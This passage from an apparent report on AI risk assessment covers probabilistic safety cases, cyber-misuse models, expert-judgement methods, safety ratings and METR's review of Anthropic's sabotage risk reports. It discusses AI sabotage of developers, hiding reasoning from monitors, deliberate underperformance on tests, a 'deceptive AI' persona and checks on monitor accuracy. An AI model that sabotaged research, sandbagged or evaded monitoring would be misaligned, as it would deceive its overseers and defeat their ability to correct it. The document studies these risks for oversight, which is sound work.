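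The tables can become very large, because an event with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Assessors often simplify by giving each cause its own chance of producing the event. They can also add a "leak", the chance that the event happens through a cause nobody listed.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a chain of claims, so an assessor can also use probabilities to estimate how confident to be in its main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this on part of a case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It depended on three narrower claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and the model would go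 offline within one day after that.

Each narrower claim needed evidence and a justification for relying on that evidence. Moving from the three claims to the main one needed another justification, which made seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, confidence in the claim is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

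Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence, but the second gives a valid minimum however the components are related.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three claims given their evidence, and allowed for some doubt about the justifications. Multiplying the confidences in all seven components gave about 20%. The second method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. With either method, 95% confidence in the main claim would require about 99.3% confidence in every component. They thought this would be extremely difficult to reach, and the seven components were only a small part of a full safety case.

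The product can be too low. If one well-run team is responsible for monitoring, updates and shutdown, the three claims will tend to be true together. Leaving the justifications aside, the chance that all three hold could be as high as 60%, compared with 43% if they are independent. The product also falls with every uncertain claim an author adds, so a more thorough case can score worse than a superficial one. The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method, allow manual corrections for this, but those are subjective. They recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

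Several separate arguments for one claim can raise confidence in it. If three independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are unsound. Anthropic's three claims about Claude Opus 4 were not independent in this way.

Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk it describes. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and thinks the chance would be 10% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 10%), or about 0.6%. More than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the 0.1% would change the total very little.

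### Broad bands for AI risks

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, few publications so far provide a foundation for modelling AI risks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that uses broad probability bands, because they think exact probabilities would give false precision about unprecedented events.

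Assessors start from a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They look for harm from the system's competence as well as from its mistakes. The worst cases may combine the two, as when a system is good at planning but bad at foreseeing side effects.

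They then break each scenario into steps. A simple version is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. Assessors assign each scenario one of nine likelihood levels, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. They also assign it one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

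The summary gives the highest risk level found for each group of system features, and the highest overall. This keeps a severe risk from disappearing in an average, but it does not add up risk across scenarios. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 0.01% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1%, yet the summary would show the same risk level as for a single scenario. Readers can partly correct for this with a separate table that counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity.

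The framework is implemented as a spreadsheet, which was an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Specialists from high-risk industries had reviewed the design and liked how it breaks down scenarios and records uncertainty. They also suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Their approval is some evidence that the process is sensible, but it does not show that the resulting risk levels are accurate.

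### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI went further and calculated losses in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models, each for one kind of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Each model's inputs are the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

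The researchers first used incident statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers little or no help. They then estimated how each input would change as AI improved. They measured capability with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated what value an input would have if a particular task were the hardest one an AI could reliably do. Once these estimates link benchmark scores to inputs, an assessor can enter a new model's score without consulting the experts again.

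Collecting the estimates took a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a structured exercise on one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a discussion. To produce estimates for all nine models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

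The simulations combined these ranges, using one expert's inputs for each run. If that expert was optimistic about both attackers' skills and their numbers, the run reflected both. This keeps errors that probably go together from cancelling out.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available at the time raised expected damage above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably do every benchmark task. All four inputs contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

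The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more from the humans' and often showed much smaller increases. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts were more certain than the humans, especially about more capable AI, where there is less experience to justify certainty.

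Murray and colleagues ran several other checks on the simulated experts. The experts' estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI could do, and responded sensibly to changes in attackers' skills and targets' defences. Their trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. When the researchers described the same AI with different benchmarks, the estimated increases differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

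These checks show that the simulated experts are fairly coherent, but not that their estimates are right. There is little data on the damage AI has actually caused to test the estimates against. The cyber models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying an open model. The models therefore do not account for a developer's safeguards and cannot, as they stand, measure the residual risk of a particular deployment.

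Both benchmarks are also poor guides to some steps in an attack, such as tricking employees. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues left out explicit shared causes and set the leak for unlisted routes to zero. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet, which seems right.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument about numbers in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering probabilistic assessment of nuclear power. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT used event trees and fault trees to analyse two reactors, and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

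In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not say whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It criticised the data and the statistics, including the treatment of failures with a common cause. When the study's team did not know how closely failures were linked, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the probabilities under complete independence and complete dependence. For three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, those probabilities are 0.1% and 10%, so the rule gives 1%. The rule has no real justification, though 1% may be a reasonable guess. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

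Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood the problem reduced the emergency cooling. The study had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The study was more reliable about which dangers mattered than about how uncertain their probabilities were.

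The Lewis group had also recommended using event trees and fault trees more widely, and regulators later did. But Rasmussen's team understated its uncertainty even though it had failure records for pumps and valves. AI assessors have no comparable records of AI systems sabotaging their developers, so they should expect their own ranges to be too narrow.

### Objections to numbers

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that hardware methods are the wrong model for AI. Physical parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often a valve fails. Software failures are systematic, so a flaw keeps causing failures under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. She thinks that measuring random failure rates would not uncover such flaws, and that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without defining the setting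 in which it will operate.

One answer is that a probability can express the assessor's uncertainty, as it does in SaferAI's simulations, even if the system does not fail at random. The calculation is then meaningful, but the assessor has no measured failure rate to correct a bad guess. Khlaaf still uses some numbers. In one example, she puts the likelihood of harmful bias in a language model's output in a band between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

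A more general objection is that numbers look more precise than they are. A reader may take 0.9% for a measurement when every input was a guess. The figure also covers only the pathways somebody thought of. If unlisted pathways have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total for the nine-pathway example rises to 1.9%, and more than half of that comes from pathways the model omits. Leaving them out amounts to assuming their probability is zero, which is hard to defend.

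In *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical estimates only where modelling is possible. They consider cyberattacks suitable because there are long records of past attacks and small AI-enabled incidents will probably come before large ones. Where the error bars would be unacceptably large, they prefer to describe representative scenarios systematically. They think the severity of losing control of an AI is especially hard to estimate, which supports Anthropic's decision not to give a probability of sabotage.

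A verdict in words depends on many of the same guesses as a numerical estimate. Someone who calls a risk "very low" because there are three safeguards has assumed something about how often the safeguards fail together, even if they haven't written it down. Once the assumption is a number, critics can dispute it and see how much it affects the verdict. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to publish even very uncertain estimates, since experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

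The three safeguards show how this can help. The table gives the chance that every safeguard fails after each of three possible improvements.

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth safeguard with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve each safeguard's overall failure rate, with the shared fault unchanged | 2.00% |
| Halve the chance of the shared fault | 1.07% |

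Reducing the shared fault helps far more than either of the other changes, and would still help most if that fault were four times rarer than assumed. A developer could therefore decide what to fix first without trusting the 2.05% figure. Showing that the risk is below a fixed limit would require much better evidence. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no current model of AI risk could support a claim that precise.

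## Expert judgement, risk words and ratings

People supply most of the inputs to a probability model of AI risk. In Anthropic's risk reports, they also combine the ratings of separate pathways into an overall verdict. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for nearly a century and have found that people are good at collecting relevant facts but less good at combining them.

### Clinical and mechanical prediction

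*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the research back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

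Burgess used a mechanical method, in which a fixed rule combines the facts and anyone who applies it gets the same result. The psychiatrists used the clinical method, in which a person thinks the facts over and forms an impression. The methods differ in how they combine the facts, so a mechanical rule can still include a nurse's opinion of a patient as an input.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons and found that clinical judgement had almost never beaten the rule. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the experts had all the information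 the rule used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference.

Rules do well partly because they weigh facts the same way in every case. According to Grove and Meehl, people give facts poor weights and apply those weights inconsistently from case to case. The exact weights seem to matter less than one might expect, since rules with equal or even random weights often do very well.

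The advantage is small, however. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the average advantage in the 2000 meta-analysis as about an eighth of a standard deviation. In medical diagnosis there may be no advantage. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement, although there were few studies to review.

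### When there is no formula

An assessor of catastrophic AI risk has no past outcomes to learn from, whereas Burgess had 3,000. Mellers and colleagues describe the same difficulty in predicting wars. Nobody can observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war, earlier wars differ from it in many ways, and analysts may not agree on whether a truce has ended a war.

It is also hard to find out who is right when the events are rare. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a certain kind of deployment at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. If 100 independent deployments each ran for a year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 37% under the first estimate and 90% under the second. A year without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1.

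Grove and Meehl accept that "one cannot use something one does not have", but they suggest that experts who lack a tested formula can write a formula from their pooled opinions. They expect it to do at least as well as the same experts judging case by case. For example, Anthropic could have adopted a rule that a sabotage pathway is low-risk if at least one factor against it is strong or at least two are moderate. By Anthropic's own ratings for Claude Opus 4, eight of the nine pathways would have passed. The ninth, leaks, had one moderate factor and several weak ones. Anthropic rated leaks as low-risk because the harm would be limited, which is a sensible reason to depart from the rule, but a written rule would have required it to declare the exception.

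Researchers have long disagreed about how often assessors should make exceptions to a formula. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knew the professor had just broken a leg would ignore it. Grove and Meehl warn against treating ordinary hunches in the same way. If experts were usually right when they overruled a formula, they would beat it overall, and the studies show that they don't. Some good exceptions may still be hidden among cases where the experts were merely inconsistent. A broken leg is easy to verify and its effect is obvious. It is at least easy to verify that filters were off for 133 million contractor chats, and this plainly means a safeguard was missing. An assessor's feeling that a model is trustworthy is a much weaker reason to override a rule.

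People can also get better at forecasting without a formula. Mellers and colleagues took part in tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of hundreds of political and economic events. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and forecasters who discussed questions in teams did better than those who worked alone. More than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together came from reducing random error. Averaging several people's estimates also helps mainly by reducing random error.

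The average of several forecasts can be too close to 50%. If several people each have different evidence for a 70% probability, the combined evidence may justify 90%. The tournament team therefore moved some averages further from 50%. It found no reason to do this for its best forecasters, who had already shared what they knew. Assessors who have all read the same risk report also have much the same evidence, so their agreement is little more evidence than one careful reader's opinion.

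### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that tests experts before using their answers. It is known as the Classical Model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which means checking whether the true answers could plausibly have come from the probabilities an expert gave. It has five steps:

1. The analysts write questions about the unknown quantities they need. They add calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts do, or will by the end of the study.
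2. For each quantity, every expert gives a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The analysts score statistical accuracy, by comparing where the true answers fell with where the expert's ranges implied they would fall.
4. They score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, give no weight to anyone below a cut-off for accuracy, and combine the experts' answers to the original questions.

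Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions. One of the true answers falls outside Alice's ranges, as expected, and she scores 0.68 for accuracy. Bob's ranges are much narrower, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them, three on each side, and he scores 0.002. Even if his ranges are twice as informative as hers, he gets only about half a percent of the total weight, because narrow ranges are useful only from someone whose ranges usually contain the true answer.

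*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* applied the method to future resistance to antibiotics, and *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* applied it to the foods that make people ill in three African countries. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally. Performance weighting also did better in 26 of the 33 studies when analysts tested the weights on questions they had not used to set them.

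Calibration questions for AI could cover how a new model will score on a test, how often a red team will get past a monitor, or how many security incidents a developer will record next quarter. The answers would be known within months. But someone who predicts test scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model has a hidden goal. The method would be valuable for identifying overconfident experts, though it would not show that the others are right about events that have never happened.

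### Scoring the parts before the whole

An assessor impressed by a model's good behaviour in audits may then read ambiguous evidence about monitoring too favourably. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol as a remedy for business decisions, such as whether to buy another company.

The group first agrees on a short list of factors that should determine the decision. Different people then assess each factor separately, using only the evidence relevant to it and comparing the case with similar ones where they can. They record a score for each factor before anyone discusses the decision as a whole. Finally, the group looks at all the scores together and makes an overall judgement, which need not be their average. Members use intuition only at this stage, after they have seen all the evidence.

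Kahneman had tried something similar in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. The scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old free-form interviews had. The overall impressions were about as good as the sum of the six scores, which suggests that intuition is more useful after someone has examined the parts. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, a study of tools for predicting reoffending, notes that structured professional judgement does about as well as statistical tools when researchers simply add up its item scores, whereas unstructured judgement does worse.

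In an AI assessment, separate people could score the model's capabilities, its alignment audit, the monitoring and the security. But these parts depend on each other. Anthropic trusted its audit of Claude Opus 4 partly because the model seemed too unreliable to fool it, so a person scoring the audit alone would not know how much to trust it. One solution is to ask that person for conditional scores, such as how reassuring the audit would be if the model could reliably complete hour-long tasks and if it could not. Once the group has the capability score, it can use the audit score that applies.

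The protocol makes judgements more independent, but it does not improve the evidence they are based on. Support for the protocol also comes mainly from research on hiring, where employers eventually learn how well their choices worked out.

### What "very low but not negligible" conveys

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to summarise uncertain evidence for governments, and it defines its terms in advance. It expresses likelihood with a set of words that stand for ranges of probability. The main ones are:

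| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how far it agrees. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone told only that a coin may be weighted, but not which way, might also say 50%, but with low confidence.

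Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" gives no confidence level, range or time period. For novel weapons, Anthropic did separate the level of risk from its confidence in that level, calling the risk "low" and adding that there was "substantial uncertainty". But "low risk" is ambiguous, since it meant limited harm for leaks and a low probability for sandbagging.

The IPCC's words would not help much here without changes. On its scale, a 9% chance of catastrophe is "very unlikely", though few people would call that a very low risk. The lowest term covers everything from 1% down to zero, which includes most of the probabilities debated for catastrophes. A 0.01% chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and it is not obvious whether to call that risk "negligible". Bands that shrink by a factor of ten, like those in Wisakanto and colleagues'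 framework, suit such risks better.

Readers also interpret words differently, even when they have a key. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the IPCC's probability terms. In a 2009 study, American volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probabilities they thought the authors intended. Their estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, even when they could look those definitions up. A 2014 study found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Putting the numerical range beside the term in each sentence brought the answers closer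 to the definitions.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a more severe event. Some readers of a risk report may therefore take "very low" to mean several per cent, and others practically zero.

A numerical range would reduce that confusion and show whether risk is changing. Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly the same words, although it had lowered seven of its ratings for factors other than alignment. If it had given a range for each model, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next six months" (an invented figure), readers could have compared the two. They could also have combined the ranges with estimates for other developers, which is impossible with adjectives.

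A wide range with an explicit statement of low confidence seems more honest than "very low" alone, because that phrase also implies an upper limit but leaves readers to guess it. False precision is still a danger, and the IPCC's guidance supports some caution. Under that guidance, authors generally use likelihood terms only for findings with fairly strong evidence, and state only their confidence when the evidence is weak.

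### Averages, weights and worst cases

Organisations that rate AI models or companies have to combine many scores into one, and the rule they choose can change the result. Suppose a deployment scores 9 out of 10 for resistance to misuse, 9 for alignment and 2 for security against theft. A simple average gives 6.7, an average that counts security twice gives 5.5, and taking the lowest score gives 2.

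The right rule depends on how the parts are related. If a thief could take the model and remove its protections, the other two scores would matter little, so the worst score is the best guide to that danger. If the three scores were for safeguards that could each stop the same attack, the worst score would greatly overstate the risk. An average makes most sense when each score covers a separate share of the model's use and the harms add up.

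The Systemic Risk Index lets users switch between average and worst-case scores. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the index, which uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The researchers gave 18 models several versions of each item, including rewordings and a simulated workplace scenario, and scored the responses from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The average score uses every version, while the worst-case score averages only the lowest result for each item.

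Every model's score fell by between 14 and 37 points under the worst-case rule. Claude Sonnet 5's fell least, from 87.9 to 73.1, and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fell most, from 72.4 to 35.8. Google's Gemma 4 31B had almost exactly the same average as Llama, so the two would look equally safe from their averages alone, but Gemma's worst-case score was 50.3.

Some fall is unavoidable unless a model scores the same on every version of an item, because the lowest of several scores cannot be above their average. If a model responds safely 90% of the time, independently in each of five versions, all five responses will be safe for only 59% of items. A model that always fails on the same tenth of the items would stay at 90%. The worst-case rule penalises a model for being inconsistent as well as for being unsafe. This is appropriate when assessing the risk from attackers,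 who can rephrase a request until something works, but less so for ordinary users who ask once. Part of the fall may also come from changes in what the items test. In a sample of 96 rewritten items, a human judge thought that 83% tested the same harm as the original, and only 67% did for manipulation.

Users can also choose how much a model's capability counts. If *s* is its safety score, *c* its capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the combined score is:

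score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 50, and a weak model has scores of 70 and 20. With no weight on capability, the strong model leads by 90 to 70. With the weight *w* at 0.5, the weak model leads by 75 to 67. The weighting gives a model credit for being able to do little harm, but the data can't determine how much credit it should get.

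Emmerson and colleagues do not intend the index to certify any model or company as safe. Their small survey of users suggests this may be the hardest point to convey. Of 21 people, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Ratings of companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated companies by their written policies. They scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 51%.

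Here too, the companies' ranking depends on the rule for combining scores. The table shows the published overall scores of the top five companies beside two alternatives calculated from the same area scores.

| Company | Overall score | Weakest area | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
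| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 23% |

Anthropic leads because of its governance score, and OpenAI comes first under either of the other rules. G42, an Emirati company, drops from third to fifth when governance is excluded. The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework.

The study measures whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A company could score well for setting thresholds that are much too high. The ratings also go out of date. For example, the one for Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its policy, not the rewritten version 3.

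The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. Its summer edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), and Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

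This method applies a mechanical rule to expert judgements, much like the protocol of Kahneman and his co-authors. It avoids a rigid checklist, but readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because their individual grades are confidential. The equal average also lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, even when the strength does nothing to reduce the weakness. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety, though publishing more about a model does not keep it under control.

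The two ratings are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute had its own panel grade safety frameworks but used indicators and underlying evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between the two ratings in that domain is weaker confirmation than it looks. Disagreement between ratings can simply mean that they measured different things. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's written commitments one point above Google DeepMind's, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

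### From a company's grade to a deployment's risk

A company gets a single grade for all its deployments, even when their risks differ. Anthropic protected Claude Sonnet 4 less heavily than Claude Opus 4.6, and gives models more powerful access inside the company than customers give them, but its C+ covers all of these. Readers can also learn little from a good grade about what a model can do. The Institute's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. So the company with the best grade had built one of the most dangerous models, and a company with an F may pose less risk today if its models are much weaker.

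The ratings also rely mainly on public information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft because they rarely disclose it. For a particular deployment, that spending could matter more than most of the 37 indicators.

An assessor can still use a company rating to decide how much to trust the company's own claims. If a company has no internal audit and has broken earlier commitments, its unsupported claim that staff review every monitoring alert deserves less weight, and the assessor has more reason to ask for the logs.

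## Outside review and access to private evidence

A company can refuse to show an assessor its logs, and most companies publish little about how they train, monitor and use their models internally. Since August 2025, METR has had access to private evidence when reviewing several of Anthropic's risk assessments. This let METR check far more than an ordinary reader can, but readers cannot see much of the evidence it checked.

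### The procedure for the pilot report

METR began its official review of the pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft and the redactions it planned to make. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first could not show it to the rest of METR. Anthropic asked for public comment on the argument and the redactions.

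Anthropic also gave METR sample data from its alignment assessments, the evidence it had used to place Claude Opus 4 below its next autonomy threshold, and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. METR got the rest of its evidence by asking questions in writing and on calls.

Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions to confirm or deny with a short explanation. METR could not observe most of these things for itself, and expected its analysis to depend on them. The assumptions included the following:

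- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous abilities.
- The model had no surprising abilities or tools that METR had not heard about.
- The model did not do an unusual amount of computation out of sight between the words it produced.
- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning, which might teach it to leave such thoughts out.
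- Anthropic had not seen the model do badly on tests on purpose at any stage of training, and had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR had enough access to get roughly the same performance from the model as Anthropic could.

A developer may leave an awkward fact out of its report because it thinks the fact is unimportant. A checklist makes such omissions harder to excuse, because a developer that confirms a false assumption has either misled the reviewer or failed to check. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public has only the questions.

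METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the checklist.

One interview is a very weak check. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one randomly chosen member of that staff would reveal the problem 10% of the time, while interviewing 15 would reveal it 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Volunteers are not a random sample, and METR did not expect its practices to withstand a developer trying to game the review.

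Follow-up questions turned out to be more useful. METR asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more effective computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- training pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it

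Anthropic responded on all five. It said it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage. METR could not directly verify the computation estimates.

The question about training pressure led Anthropic to discover its internal miscommunication. Anthropic had indicated on the checklist that the pressure was negligible, so an honest developer can give a wrong answer. An interview might also have missed the mistake if the employee shared the misunderstanding. Asking what the answer was based on revealed the mistake.

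### Grades and severity

METR judged each major claim in three ways. Adequacy of information depended on whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have supplied more. Analytical rigour depended on whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic had stated it with the right level of confidence. Agreement was METR's own view of the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

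For the first two, the grade depends on the most serious issue. A claim with only minor issues is "sufficient", a claim with a significant issue is "non-critical", and a claim with an issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion is "critical". The table shows how METR graded five of the pilot's claims.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
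|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |

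With agreement in its own column, a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR did exactly that in 2026.

The number of issues fell from 23 to 12 during the review, but Anthropic resolved more than 11, since some of the final 12 were new. The lower count does not mean the risk is lower, because Anthropic could resolve some issues just by stating a claim more carefully, which improves the report but doesn't change the model.

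The Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal review ran in parallel with METR's, and Anthropic published both with the report. Internal reviewers can ask colleagues for data without negotiating access, but they work for the company whose argument they are checking. METR is independent of the company but has to negotiate access. It saw an unredacted draft of the internal review, so it could learn what doubts people with better access had. Sharing the draft is an easy way to combine the strengths of both reviews, as long as internal reviewers stay candid when they know an outsider will read their work.

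### The case on automated research

METR's next disagreement was more fundamental. Its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so the argument relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

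METR's most damaging objection was that the answers people could choose from were too coarse. The most sceptical answer was that Opus 4.6 was "unlikely" to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. Somebody who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as somebody who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result would not have shown that the chance was "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

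METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work. In a randomised trial METR published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The same error in Anthropic's survey would have made the risk look higher than it was, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat such answers as measurements.

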